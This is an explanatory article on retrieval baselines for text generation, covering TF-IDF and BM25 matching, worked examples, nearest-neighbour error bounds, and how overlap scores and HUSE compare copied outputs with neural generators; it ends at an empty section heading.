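# Retrieval baselines for text generation: how well copying the nearest training example competes with neural generators

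## How a retrieval baseline works

Text generation is the task of producing text in response to an input, such as a headline for a news article, a caption for a photograph, a one-line description of a change to a program, or a reply to a message. In *A Survey on Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation*, Li, Su and colleagues (2022) write most of these tasks as a single mapping, y = f(x), where x is the input and y is the output text. Since the mid-2010s, most work on text generation has used neural networks that learn f from many examples and then generate y one word at a time.

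A retrieval baseline stores the training examples, finds the one whose input is most similar to the new input, and returns that example's output unchanged. A programmer can build one in an afternoon from ordinary search software. The basic version needs no training, and its outputs are as fluent as the human-written text it copies. Researchers call it a baseline because it is a simple system they run alongside a more ambitious one to help readers interpret the ambitious one's score. On some tasks and by some measures, copying has matched or beaten neural networks; elsewhere it has lost badly. The result depends a good deal on how researchers measure the outputs, which is the main reason to look closely at such a simple method.

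### The store and the competing systems

The baseline copies from a collection of input-output pairs called its store. The store is usually the competing network's training set, so the two systems start from the same information. The network compresses the pairs into numerical weights, while the baseline keeps them whole. The nearest neighbour is the stored example closest to the new input under a chosen similarity measure.

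Before neural networks, the natural competitor to retrieval was phrase-based translation, a statistical method developed for translating between languages. Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, applied it to Twitter by treating posts as the source language and replies as the target. Their system learnt a table of phrase pairs, such as "wish me luck" and "good luck", from about 1.3 million conversations. To write a reply, it searched for the combination of phrases that scored best on how strongly they were associated with the post and how much the result looked like an ordinary reply. Without modification, the method mostly repeated words from the post. Given a post about a soup that smelled gorgeous, it produced "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" In conversations, a word in a post is most strongly associated with the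 same word in the reply, so the researchers had to delete phrase pairs in which one side contained the other and penalise words that the post and reply shared.

Sequence-to-sequence networks came next. The encoder turns the input into lists of numbers, which the decoder uses to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The decoder picks a word, then repeats the computation with that word added. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs in the training set become probable. Large language models also write word by word, but developers first train them on enormous quantities of general text, and a user can then set the task with a written instruction. These models are by far the strongest generators today, and most published comparisons of copying and generating predate them.

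Li and colleagues describe copied replies as often informative and grammatical, since people wrote them, but poor when the new conversation differs substantially from any in the store. Networks that write from scratch cope better with unfamiliar input but tend to give dull, safe replies such as "Me too".

### From text to a similarity score

The program first reads the store once to build an index that lists, for each word, the stored inputs that contain it. It then uses the index to compare each new input only with stored inputs that share at least one word with it. Search engines use the same method to handle large collections, and it lets a baseline run over millions of pairs on modest hardware.

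It then has to convert each text into a form a computer can compare. The classic choice is a vector, a list of numbers that records how many times each word in the vocabulary appears in the text. This is called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order. "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary" have identical vectors, an example given in *Dot products*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook on information retrieval.

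Raw counts give too much influence to common words, and the usual remedy is a weighting scheme called TF-IDF. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, define it as the product of two quantities:

tf(t, d) = 1 + log₁₀ count(t, d) if the word t occurs in the text d, and 0 otherwise

idf(t) = log₁₀ (N / df(t))

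Here N is the number of texts in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain t. Term frequency grows slowly with a word's count, so a word that occurs a hundred times gets a weight of 3 rather than 100. Inverse document frequency (idf) is higher for words that occur in fewer texts. Among Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in one and has an idf of 1.57. "Good" occurs in all 37, so its idf is 0 and a match on it contributes nothing.

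The usual similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products, so only shared words contribute. Dividing by the vectors' lengths, in the denominator, helps keep a long text from outscoring a short one with the same content merely because its counts are larger. The score runs from 0, for texts with no weighted words in common, to 1, for texts whose words have the same relative weights. The base of the logarithm in idf doesn't affect the score, since changing it multiplies every weight by the same constant, which cancels.

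BM25, the main alternative, treats repetition and length differently. In the form that Jurafsky and Martin give, the score of a stored text d for a query q is a sum over the query's words:

BM25(q, d) = Σ log(N / df(t)) × tf(t, d) / (k × (1 − b + b × |d| / avg) + tf(t, d))

In this formula |d| is the length of the text, avg is the average length in the collection, and tf is usually the plain count. The constant k controls how quickly repetition stops mattering. For a text of average length and k = 1.2, one occurrence of a word contributes 45 percent of its idf, two contribute 63 percent, and ten contribute 89 percent, and the total never exceeds the full idf. The constant b controls how heavily the formula discounts long texts. At 0 there is no discount, and at 1 the discount is fully proportional to length. Common settings are k between 1.2 and 2 and b = 0.75. BM25 scores aren't capped at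 1, so they rank stored texts against one another but don't measure closeness on a fixed scale.

After the ranking, the program returns the output attached to the top-ranked input. Some baselines add a step. One for image captions fetches many neighbours and returns the caption most like the others. One for commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, fetches a shortlist by cosine similarity and picks from it with a finer comparison. Both still return a stored sentence word for word.

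### A worked example

Suppose the store holds four messages with their replies, and the new message is "train late again today". The table gives both similarity scores, using natural logarithms and, for BM25, k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

| Stored input | Stored output | TF-IDF cosine | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| my train is late again | hope you get home soon | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| my cat is late for dinner | poor hungry cat | 0.08 | 0.30 |
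| the train was packed today | try the earlier one | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| happy birthday to my sister | have a great party | 0 | 0 |

No word repeats within a text, so every tf is 1 and each word's weight is its idf. A word in one stored input, such as "again" or "today", gets ln(4/1) = 1.386. A word in two, such as "train" or "late", gets ln(4/2) = 0.693. "My" occurs in three and gets ln(4/3) = 0.288.

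The new message has weights 0.693, 0.693, 1.386 and 1.386, so its vector has length 2.19, the square root of the sum of the weights' squares. The first stored input has length 1.86. The two texts share "train", "late" and "again", so their dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 + 1.92 = 2.88 and their cosine similarity is 2.88 / (2.19 × 1.86) = 0.71. The third stored input shares "train" and "today" with the new message, but it also contains "the", "was" and "packed", which are all rare in such a small store. These unshared words lengthen its vector and lower the cosine to 0.38. The baseline returns the output paired with the first input, "hope you get home soon".

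The reply is decent but slightly lucky, because nothing in the message indicates that the traveller is heading home. The baseline would give the same reply to a commuter late for work.

Small changes to the message can produce a poor reply, because the program only compares words. If "late" is changed to "early", the message becomes good news, but "early" occurs in none of the stored inputs and so has no weight. The first pair still wins, by 0.62 to 0.40, and the reply is "hope you get home soon". If "again" is dropped from the original message instead, the result is "train late today", which means nearly the same thing. But the message has lost the rare word it shared with the first pair, so the third pair now leads by 0.50 to 0.30. The reply is "try the earlier one", which is little use to someone already waiting on the platform. For "tram delayed once more", every similarity is zero, because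 none of the four words occurs in the store. The program then needs a rule for what to do without a match, and a published baseline's rule may be quite crude.

A larger store makes such mismatches rarer, since it probably contains another complaint about a tram. It can't eliminate them, because word matching doesn't take meaning into account.

### Matching inputs and matching outputs

The method so far is input matching: compare the new input with stored inputs, and return the output paired with the closest one. When inputs and outputs are the same sort of text, as in conversation, there is a second option. Output matching compares the new input directly with the stored outputs and returns the closest output. Ritter and colleagues write the two strategies as follows, where s is the new message and (sᵢ, rᵢ) is a stored message with its reply:

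Input matching: return the rᵢ whose sᵢ maximises sim(s, sᵢ)

Output matching: return the rᵢ that maximises sim(s, rᵢ)

The argument for output matching is that a good reply usually stays on the message's topic and reuses some of its words, even though a reply isn't supposed to resemble the message it answers. Input matching needs the new message to resemble an old one and the old message's reply to be relevant to it. The second condition can fail because people often answer a post with something that has little to do with it. Ritter and colleagues still expected input matching to win, but their human judges preferred output matching.

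In the toy store, output matching fails on "train late again today" because no stored reply contains any of those words. It works well for "my cat is hungry", where the reply "poor hungry cat" has a cosine of 0.82 with the message. Input matching picks the same reply because the stored message it answers, about a cat that was late for dinner, scores 0.60. Output matching also fails when a stored reply repeats the message exactly, because that reply gets a perfect score and the program echoes the user.

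Output matching needs only a collection of sentences, not inputs paired with outputs. Cobot, an early chat program described in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000), worked in roughly this way. It was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users talked to one another in simulated rooms. When a user addressed Cobot, the program compared the words of the remark with the sentences of a few long documents, weighted each sentence by the number of matching words, and drew one at random in proportion to the weights. If nothing matched, it used prepared responses. The first document was the Unabomber's manifesto, and later ones included the script of *Planet of the Apes*. Because of the random draw, Cobot was not a strict nearest-neighbour method. Isbell and colleagues admit that most of its remarks were complete non sequiturs. They also noticed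 that users seemed to ignore the senseless exchanges and remember the apt ones, which is a reason to distrust a handful of sample dialogues as evidence for any chat system.

Matching an input to stored outputs by their words fails when the two have no vocabulary in common, as with a photograph and its caption or an English sentence and its French translation. Researchers can instead train a program to represent both as vectors in a shared space. Li and colleagues describe a translation system that compares a source sentence directly with stored sentences in the target language, so it doesn't need to store translated pairs.

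### Learning the similarity measure

TF-IDF and BM25 both count shared words, so "tram delayed" and "train late" score zero despite their similar meanings. Dense embeddings address this by representing each text as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, computed by a neural network. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings or uses. The similarity score is then the inner product or the cosine of two lists. The baseline otherwise works the same way, ranking the stored examples and copying one output.

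*Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Dodge, Gane and colleagues at Facebook, 2015) describes TF-IDF cosine as the standard measure for retrieval baselines in dialogue and compares it with a simple learnt alternative. The alternative sums one trained vector per word for the message, does the same for each candidate reply, and compares the sums. It is trained to score the true reply above the others. In one test, on film discussions from Reddit, each system ranked 10,001 candidate replies, one of which was the true reply. The TF-IDF baseline put it in the top ten 23.7 percent of the time, against roughly 0.1 percent for a random ranking. The learnt vectors raised this to 27.6 percent, and a memory network, which also weighs earlier turns of the conversation, reached 29.2 percent. An LSTM, a recurrent neural network then popular for generating text, scored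 11.8 percent.

The researchers attributed the LSTM's poor result to the length of Reddit posts. The test also involved only choosing replies, not writing them, and the wrong candidates came from unrelated discussions, so a system could score well by recognizing the topic. On a second collection, technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the task was to pick the true reply out of ten. This time the LSTM beat the baseline, scoring 55.2 percent to the baseline's 48.8, while a plain recurrent network scored 37.9 and the best memory network 63.7.

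A program can also learn to judge a message and a reply together. *Filter, Rank, and Transfer the Knowledge* (Jafarpour and Burges, 2010) describes a chatbot that did this before neural networks were the default. It chose its replies from more than two million Twitter conversations and a smaller set of blog comments. A fast filter first removed common words and assigned each remaining word to a cluster of words that appear in similar contexts. It linked two clusters whenever a word from one occurred in a stored message and a word from the other occurred in its reply. A question about hiking could therefore lead to replies about peaks, even if they had no words in common. An ensemble of decision trees then ranked the remaining candidates on about 300 features, including grammar, synonyms and links between Wikipedia articles, and a final ranker chose the reply.

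Jafarpour and Burges trained the trees to tell each message's true reply from random ones. The trees gave high scores to the true replies but also to many wrong ones. With ten random replies for each true one, a program that rejects every pair is wrong 9 percent of the time, and the trained ranker did only 1.5 percent better. The labels were part of the problem, because a random reply such as "lol" can suit almost any message, and even people could not always pick out the true reply. So the researchers built a web game in which players accepted or rejected replies and typed their own after three failures. The game produced 800 clean examples, and combining these with the two million noisy ones cut the test error by almost 4 percent.

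The results were uneven. When asked about the weather in Seattle, the chatbot suggested "perfect weather for a day off". When told "I play football a lot", it sensibly asked how long the user had been playing, but further down its list of replies was "i got to see that pic". Jafarpour and Burges thought a compelling chatbot would probably have to generate content instead of choosing it from a database.

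Modern trained rankers come in two designs, and *Distilling Knowledge For Fast Retrieval-based Chat-bots* (Vakili Tahami, Ghajar and Shakery, 2020) compares them for choosing replies. A bi-encoder turns the message and the candidate reply into vectors separately. A cross-encoder feeds both into one network, which can relate each word of the message to each word of the reply. The cross-encoder predicts better but is too slow for practical use by itself. With a million stored replies, it has to run a million times for every message, whereas a bi-encoder can compute the reply vectors in advance and encode only the new message. A common compromise is to use a faster method to pick a shortlist and a cross-encoder to reorder it.

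These refinements make it less clear what counts as a baseline. A system with a trained cross-encoder still copies, but it takes longer to build, and retrieval baselines are attractive as a yardstick because they are quick to build. When a study reports that a neural generator beat "retrieval", the significance of the result depends on which kind of retrieval system it used.

### How researchers score the outputs

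An overlap score is an easy way to judge whether a baseline or a generator did better on the same test inputs. It automatically compares each output with a reference, which is an output that a person wrote for that input.

BLEU, which researchers devised in 2002 for machine translation, is the best known. Suppose the traveller's friend had really answered "hope you get home safely tonight", and the baseline returned "hope you get home soon". BLEU takes the runs of one, two, three and four words in the output and computes what fraction of each also occurs in the reference:

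- single words: 4 of 5
- two-word runs: 3 of 4
- three-word runs: 2 of 3
- four-word runs: 1 of 2

The product of these fractions is 0.2, and its fourth root, their geometric mean, is 0.67. The output has five words and the reference six, so BLEU also applies a brevity penalty, exp(1 − 6/5) = 0.82. The score is 0.67 × 0.82, or about 0.55, which many papers would report as 55.

Suppose the output had instead been "ugh, that line is hopeless". Most people would accept this as a reply, but its BLEU is zero. Any output that shares no four-word run with the reference also scores zero, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Researchers therefore normally add up the counts over an entire test set before computing the fractions, or apply a smoothing correction. Conversation is still hard to score because a message has so many acceptable answers. Ritter and colleagues, using smoothing and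 one reference per message, got BLEU scores between 0.10 and 1.59 out of 100 for all their automatic systems.

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the output. In the example, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, gives a recall of 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Other variants count pairs of consecutive words or measure the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

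METEOR first lines up the words of the two texts, and can count synonyms or different forms of a word as matches. It then combines precision and recall, giving more weight to recall, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

CIDEr is a metric designed for image captions, where each picture has several references. It turns every caption into a TF-IDF vector of short word sequences and averages the cosine similarity between the output and each reference. Like the baseline's neighbour search, CIDEr gives rare words more weight, so an output scores higher when it shares the references' distinctive words.

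Human judgement is slower, but people can recognise a good answer that no reference contains. In a rating study, people mark each output on a scale, often separately for fluency and relevance. In a pairwise study, they see two outputs for the same input and choose the better one, which avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. However, each pair of systems needs a separate experiment. Ritter and colleagues had six systems, counting the real human replies as one, and ran experiments for six of the 15 possible pairs.

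Ritter and colleagues' procedure is a good model of the pairwise design. For each comparison, they drew 200 random posts from a later period than the training data, generated a reply with each system, and shuffled the order. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair, and the majority decided. With 200 posts, a system has to win about 57 percent of them to differ from chance at the usual 5 percent level, so the design can miss small differences. The workers also disagreed often, with an agreement coefficient mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity. For a choice between two options, this means that two workers agreed on roughly 60 to 70 percent of the pairs. Ritter and colleagues point out that disagreement is expected when both replies are good or both are bad.

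### Systems that retrieve and then write

Retrieval is now a standard part of language technology, but most systems that use it are not retrieval baselines. In retrieval-augmented generation, as Jurafsky and Martin define it, a program fetches documents likely to help with a question, and a large language model then writes an answer with those documents as input. The documents supply facts that the model lacks or might get wrong, such as recent events or the contents of a company's private files.

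Li and colleagues add a term z, the set of retrieved examples, to their formula for a generator, giving y = f(x, z). A retrieval baseline is the extreme case in which z holds one pair and f returns the stored output unchanged. In the other systems, f is a neural network, and engineers can paste the retrieved text onto the input, encode it separately and let the network attend to it, or reduce it to a skeleton for the network to fill in. Li and colleagues also report a common failure in dialogue, where the network learns to ignore the retrieved reply and behaves like an ordinary generator. The baseline avoids this failure because it always copies the retrieved output, but it can't correct a bad match.

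The kNN-LM, or k-nearest-neighbour language model, retrieves at a finer grain. Its store has one entry for every word position in a body of text: a vector that represents the words up to that point, and the word that came next. Each time the system has to produce a word, it looks up the k stored contexts closest to the current one and turns the words that followed them into a probability distribution. It then mixes that distribution with the language model's own:

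p(w) = λ × p_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(w)

A retrieval baseline makes one search for each input and copies one whole output. A system that uses a constant λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much the neighbours count may use different passages for each word, and the resulting sentence need not exist anywhere in the store.

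## What copying a neighbour can achieve in theory

Statisticians worked out how well copying can do decades before anyone compared it with neural generators. They studied classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of labels, such as the letter that a handwritten character represents. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest stored example. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with an unlimited supply of examples, the rule's error rate R satisfies

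R* ≤ R ≤ R* × (2 − M × R* / (M − 1))

Here M is the number of labels and R* is the lowest error rate that any method could reach, even one based on the exact probabilities. R* is above zero whenever the same input can carry different labels. With ten labels and an R* of 10 percent, the error rate of copying is at most 18.9 percent, and for any M it is at most twice R*. *Nonparametric Techniques*, a textbook chapter on this family of methods, notes that even with infinite data, the most complicated rule could at most halve the error rate of copying.

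### Why the bound holds

Suppose that an input x carries label i with probability pᵢ. As the store grows, the nearest stored input gets closer and closer to x, so its label comes to have the same probabilities. The copied label is then a random draw from the pᵢ, and the new input's true label is a second, independent draw. The two agree with probability Σ pᵢ², so at x

error of copying = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

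The best possible method always picks the most probable label, so its error r at x is the total probability of the other labels. For a given r, the sum of the squared label probabilities is smallest when the other labels share r equally, and that smallest sum is (1 − r)² + r² / (M − 1). The error of copying at x is therefore at most 2r − r² × M / (M − 1). Averaging over all inputs gives Cover and Hart's formula, because the average of r² is never less than the square of the average of r.

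Copying does about as well as the best possible method when one label is almost certain, because the neighbour almost always has it. It also does as well when all labels are equally likely, because every method can only guess. The gap is largest in between. With two labels, if the best method errs 25 percent of the time, copying errs up to 37.5 percent of the time. *Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* (2024), a statistician's online notebook, uses a looser bound of twice the best method's error rate, which gives 50 percent in this case, the same as random guessing.

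Cover and Hart assumed that inputs vary smoothly, which describes text poorly because thousands of people send exactly the same message. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the two-label result for every distribution of inputs and labels. He credits the statistician Charles Stone with an earlier, implicit proof.

Stored examples may also depend on one another, as successive messages in a conversation do. Holst and Irle (2001), in *Nearest Neighbor Classification with Dependent Training Sequences*, extended the result to some dependent sequences, including the successive letters of an English text. They required each input to depend only on its own label, which wouldn't be true of a chat log. But their reasoning is more general. In a large collection, the examples nearest to a new input tend to lie far apart in the sequence, so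 their labels are close to independent.

### From labels to sentences

The formula is nearly useless for text because two people rarely write the same headline word for word. The lowest possible error rate is therefore close to 100 percent, and so is the error rate of copying.

The reasoning behind the formula carries over much better. If the stored input is close enough to the new one, the copied output is an independent draw from what people would write for the new input. Its expected score is therefore the same as a second person's on any measure that judges outputs one at a time. If raters give human replies an average of 3.8 out of 5, copied replies should also average 3.8. If two people's summaries of the same article average a ROUGE of 0.3 against each other, copied summaries should also average 0.3.

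This depends on two conditions that real baselines can break. First, the program must represent the input in enough detail to tell different inputs apart. A bag of words can't distinguish two sentences that differ only in word order, so even an infinite store would return a reply drawn from the mixed replies to both. Second, the stored examples must be independent of the test item. If the test item itself is in the store, the baseline returns the reference and gets a perfect score, which no second person would match.

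### How close the neighbour has to be

According to *Nonparametric Techniques*, without further assumptions the error rate can approach its infinite-data limit arbitrarily slowly, and it need not fall steadily as the data grow. Any guarantee for a finite store therefore needs an assumption about how fast the right outputs change as the input changes.

Let d be the distance between the new input and its nearest neighbour. People would write one distribution of outputs for the new input and a slightly different one for the neighbour. The usual measure of the difference is total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no output in common. Assume that it is at most L × d, where L is a constant for the task. Then, for any score between 0 and 1,

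expected score of the copy ≥ expected score of a human draw − L × d

At most a share L × d of the probability falls on different outputs, and each of those can lower the score by at most 1 point, so copying lowers the average score by at most L × d. For example, if human replies average 0.7, L is 0.5 and the neighbour is at distance 0.2, copied replies average at least 0.6. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

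More data bring the nearest neighbour closer, but slowly. If inputs vary in D independent ways, the number of stored inputs within a distance d of the new one grows roughly as n × d^D, where n is the size of the store. The nearest neighbour lies at about the distance where this count reaches one, so its distance shrinks as n^(−1/D), the same scaling that Holst and Irle use in their proof. Halving the distance takes 2^D times as much data, which is twice as much in one dimension, 1,024 times in 10 dimensions and about a million times in 20. In 10 dimensions, a tenfold larger store brings the neighbour only 21 percent closer. Text inputs probably vary in far fewer ways than there are words in the vocabulary, but in more than two or three.

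Because distance is so hard to reduce, whether copying works depends largely on L. L is small for loosely constrained replies. "My exam is tomorrow" and "my driving test is tomorrow" are different messages, but "good luck, you'll be fine" suits both, as do most other replies people would give. A baseline can therefore copy from a fairly distant neighbour with little loss of quality.

The guarantee is useless, however, when outputs depend on names and numbers. Suppose one news story reports that a bank's profit fell 12 percent and another reports that a retailer's profit fell 21 percent. The stories may share most of their words, but no headline would be acceptable for both. The total variation between their headline distributions is therefore 1 even though the stories are very close, which makes L enormous. A larger store helps only if it contains another report of the same event, and for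 that day's news it usually doesn't.

L also depends on how the program measures distance. *Nonparametric Techniques* illustrates this by shrinking one axis to a third of its length, which changes a test point's nearest neighbour. TF-IDF also rescales axes, stretching those for rare words and flattening those for common ones. If a measure places the bank's story far from the retailer's, L falls, though the baseline may then find no close neighbour at all. For a store of ordinary size, the choice of measure can matter more than anything else. It matters much less in the limit, where Holst and Irle note that their results hold for other measures of length as well as the ordinary one.

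### A draw and the commonest answer

A system can score higher than a second person would. Suppose people answer a question in three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38 percent. A system that always gives the most common answer matches a random person 50 percent of the time, although it has no information that people lack. On a scale that sets human agreement at 100, it would score 132.

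This holds in general, because Σ pᵢ² can't exceed the largest pᵢ. The two are equal only when all the answers people give are equally likely. The same can happen with overlap scores, where the highest-scoring output is the one that shares the most, on average, with everything people might write. A bland, typical caption can be that output, which is one way for human captions to score below copied ones.

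Taking a majority vote among several neighbours, rather than copying one, makes a baseline more likely to give the most common answer. Suppose 70 percent of people give one answer to a question and 30 percent give another. Copying one neighbour matches a random person's answer 58 percent of the time. A majority vote raises this to 61 percent with three neighbours and 63 percent with five, while always giving the more common answer would reach 70 percent. These figures assume that all the neighbours are very close to the new input. In a real store, the fifth neighbour is further away than the first, so a larger vote reduces randomness but adds error from distance.

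Devroye analysed a version of the vote that suits repeated messages, in which the program returns the most common label among the stored inputs tied for nearest. This rule reaches the lowest possible error for inputs that recur exactly, and does as well as copying for other inputs. A baseline with ten thousand stored copies of "happy birthday" could use this rule to return the most frequent reply, while one that takes the first match returns an arbitrary reply. Two baselines described in the same words can therefore differ in how typical their outputs are.

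An extreme case of a typical output beating a real one comes from image generation. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) examines a common way of scoring image generators, which puts a small cloud of probability around each of many generated pictures and measures how much probability the clouds give to unseen real pictures. On handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243. Samples from a model built with k-means, which groups similar images and represents each group by its average, scored 313. This is probably because an averaged digit lies nearer to most unseen digits than any individual digit does. A score that ranks a crude summary of the data above the data themselves is a poor guide to quality, whatever the cause.

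### What single outputs don't show

*Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* points out that the nearest-neighbour rule fits its training data perfectly, since every stored example is its own nearest neighbour, and still does well on new inputs. It adds that deep neural networks' ability to do both should have been less of a surprise. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) nevertheless describes a language model that plagiarises its training sentences as having "zero generalization ability". The two statements are compatible because a copier can give an acceptable answer to a new question but can't write a sentence that isn't in its store. Looking at its outputs one at a time doesn't reveal this limit.

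Theis and colleagues consider a lookup table of training images. It produces convincing pictures because they are all real, but it does badly on log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to unseen data. Without added noise, the table gives every new image a probability of zero. Adding noise too faint to see makes the probabilities positive but still tiny.

The opposite failure is possible too. Mix a model p that has an excellent log-likelihood with a source q of pure noise, so that 1 percent of the samples come from p and 99 percent from q. Nearly every picture is now rubbish, yet the log-likelihood barely changes:

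log(0.01 p + 0.99 q) ≥ log p − log 100

A mixture that samples from a good model 1 percent of the time and from noise 99 percent of the time has a log-likelihood at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), below the model's own. This is a small loss, since models can differ by thousands of nats even on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. If a lookup table of training images replaces the noise, the mixture produces realistic pictures 99 percent of the time, and the loss is still at most 4.61 nats. Any model can therefore be made to produce good-looking samples without lowering its log-likelihood much, so sample quality and log-likelihood are largely independent.

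The argument is weaker for short texts. Over a 20-word reply, 4.61 nats is 0.23 nats per word. That would raise perplexity, the usual per-word measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by about 26 percent, which an evaluator would notice. Over a 1,000-word article, the rise is under half a percent.

Researchers often try to rule out copying by showing generated samples beside their nearest neighbours in the training set. Theis and colleagues argue that this detects only the crudest copying. They took a 28-by-28 window from each of 50,000 training images and moved it diagonally, one pixel at a time. In their examples, a shift of two pixels changed the nearest neighbour, although the pictures looked almost the same. A program that stored slightly shifted training images would therefore pass the check. The equivalent for text would be a program that changes a few words in each stored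 sentence. The check also can't detect a model that produces only a small fraction of the possible images, because a handful of samples is too few to show what is missing.

### Telling people and systems apart

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a single score that penalises both bad outputs and a narrow range of outputs. They start from an ideal judge who sees an input with one output, written by a person or a system with equal probability, and has to say which. The judge knows how likely each output is from either source. The ideal score is twice the judge's error rate, so it is 0 when the judge is always right and 1 when the judge can only guess. For a given input it equals

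1 − ½ Σ |p_human(y) − p_system(y)|

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The subtracted part is the total variation between people and the system.

Suppose a system always gives the same reply to an input, and people would give that reply with probability q. Any other reply must come from a person, so the judge always identifies it correctly. When the fixed reply appears, the judge picks the system because it is the more likely source. The judge is wrong only when a person wrote that reply, which happens in ½ × q of all cases. Doubling the error gives an ideal score of q.

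A retrieval baseline with a fixed store is such a system. If people would write "good luck" in answer to a certain message 5 percent of the time, a baseline that always returns it scores 0.05, although no rater would object to the reply. With the three answers above, a baseline that always returned the most common one would score 0.5. One that drew an answer at random from the human distribution and then always returned it would score 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2, and 0.38 on average, which is the rate at which two people would give the same answer. A program that made a fresh draw for every user would score 1, so drawing at random helps only if the system can draw again. Someone who wants one good headline may not care about this. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that some tasks need only quality, but they argue that dialogue and stories need diversity as well.

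No one knows the true probabilities of human sentences, so the researchers had to estimate the ideal score. They proved that the judge needs only two numbers for each sentence, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the system would generate it. They took the system's probability from the model itself and adjusted it for length. In place of the human probability, they asked 20 crowd workers how typical the sentence was and averaged the answers. On Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency.

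A nearest-neighbour vote uses each sentence's human rating and the probability the system gives it to classify the sentence as written by a person or by the system. The HUSE score is twice the vote's error rate. Running the vote on the human ratings alone gives a quality score. The diversity score is 1 plus HUSE minus quality, so it falls when adding the system's probabilities makes the vote more accurate.

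One of their tests compared copying with generation on story endings. Each system was given the start of a short everyday story and had to produce its final sentence. There were 96,198 examples. The baseline used BM25 to find the most similar story and returned its ending. The competitor was a standard sequence-to-sequence network of the period, sampled at temperature 1, which means it drew each word with the probability it had computed. Lower temperatures make the most probable words even more likely to be drawn.

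| System | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Neural, temperature 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

Retrieval clearly beat the network on quality. From the ratings alone, the vote misclassified about 24 percent of sentences when the endings were copied and about 7 percent when the network wrote them. The network did slightly better overall, with a HUSE of 0.06 against 0 for retrieval. Each comparison used 100 human and 100 system sentences, so the difference was six mistakes in 200. Hashimoto and colleagues judged every system inadequate for the task.

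We can learn little about this particular store from its score of zero. HUSE needs a probability for every sentence, and a retrieval program doesn't produce one. The paper doesn't explain what it used instead. The obvious choice is 1 for the copied ending and 0, or some tiny number, for everything else. That would separate copied endings from human ones perfectly unless a person happened to write the copied sentence word for word. By the definition of HUSE, any retrieval baseline would then score about zero on any open-ended task, which matches the derivation with q.

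The diversity figure has the same defect. When HUSE is 0, diversity is 1 minus quality, so a baseline that copied worse endings would get a higher diversity score. Only one of the baseline's three numbers, the 0.47 for quality, measures the endings it returned.

The researchers didn't measure retrieval on chit-chat, where it should work best because replies are loosely constrained. They wanted to save money and had observed that the copied replies were worse than those of a neural model at low temperature. That model scored 0.92 on quality at temperature 0.7 and 0.56 at temperature 1, but without ratings for the copied replies, the size of the gap is unknown. If copying did badly even with 37.3 million pairs of Reddit comments and responses to choose from, the closest comment by BM25 was probably often too different in meaning, or its response depended on details that the new comment lacked.

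## Overlap scores on headlines and summaries

If the distance argument is right, copying should fail when an output has to state the facts of one particular input, as a news headline does. In *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015) trained a neural network to write a headline from the first sentence of an article, using about 4 million pairs from Gigaword, an archive of newswire stories. They added a BM25 retrieval baseline "to control for memorizing titles from training".

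One test used 500 articles from DUC-2004, a public summarisation contest, each with four short summaries written by people. The other used 2,000 Gigaword articles held out of training, with the original headline as the only reference. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 and the share of each system's Gigaword output that also occurs in the input sentence.

| System | DUC-2004 | Gigaword | Words found in the input |
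|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline (BM25) | 11.06 | 16.91 | 29.2% |
| Opening words of the input | 22.43 | 23.14 | 100% |
| Phrase-based translation | 26.50 | 28.77 | 70.5% |
| Neural network | 26.55 | 30.88 | 85.4% |
| Neural network, tuned to reuse input words | 28.18 | 31.00 | 91.5% |
| People | 29.21 | – | 45.6% |

The baseline came last on both tests, well behind a program that prints only the start of the article. The researchers wanted to check whether the network could have gotten its score by copying the headlines of similar stories, and this result shows that it couldn't have.

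The DUC-2004 result understates how well the baseline can do. Rush and colleagues removed every article from the contest's period from the training set, so the baseline could not copy another report of the same event. The contest also expected summaries of roughly 14 words and scored only how much of the reference a system covered, which put the baseline at a disadvantage because the average training headline had 8.3 words. Neither problem applied on Gigaword, where the test stories came at random from the same archive as the training set. The baseline's score there was 55 percent of the tuned network's, compared with 39 percent on DUC-2004.

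### Better ranking and its ceiling

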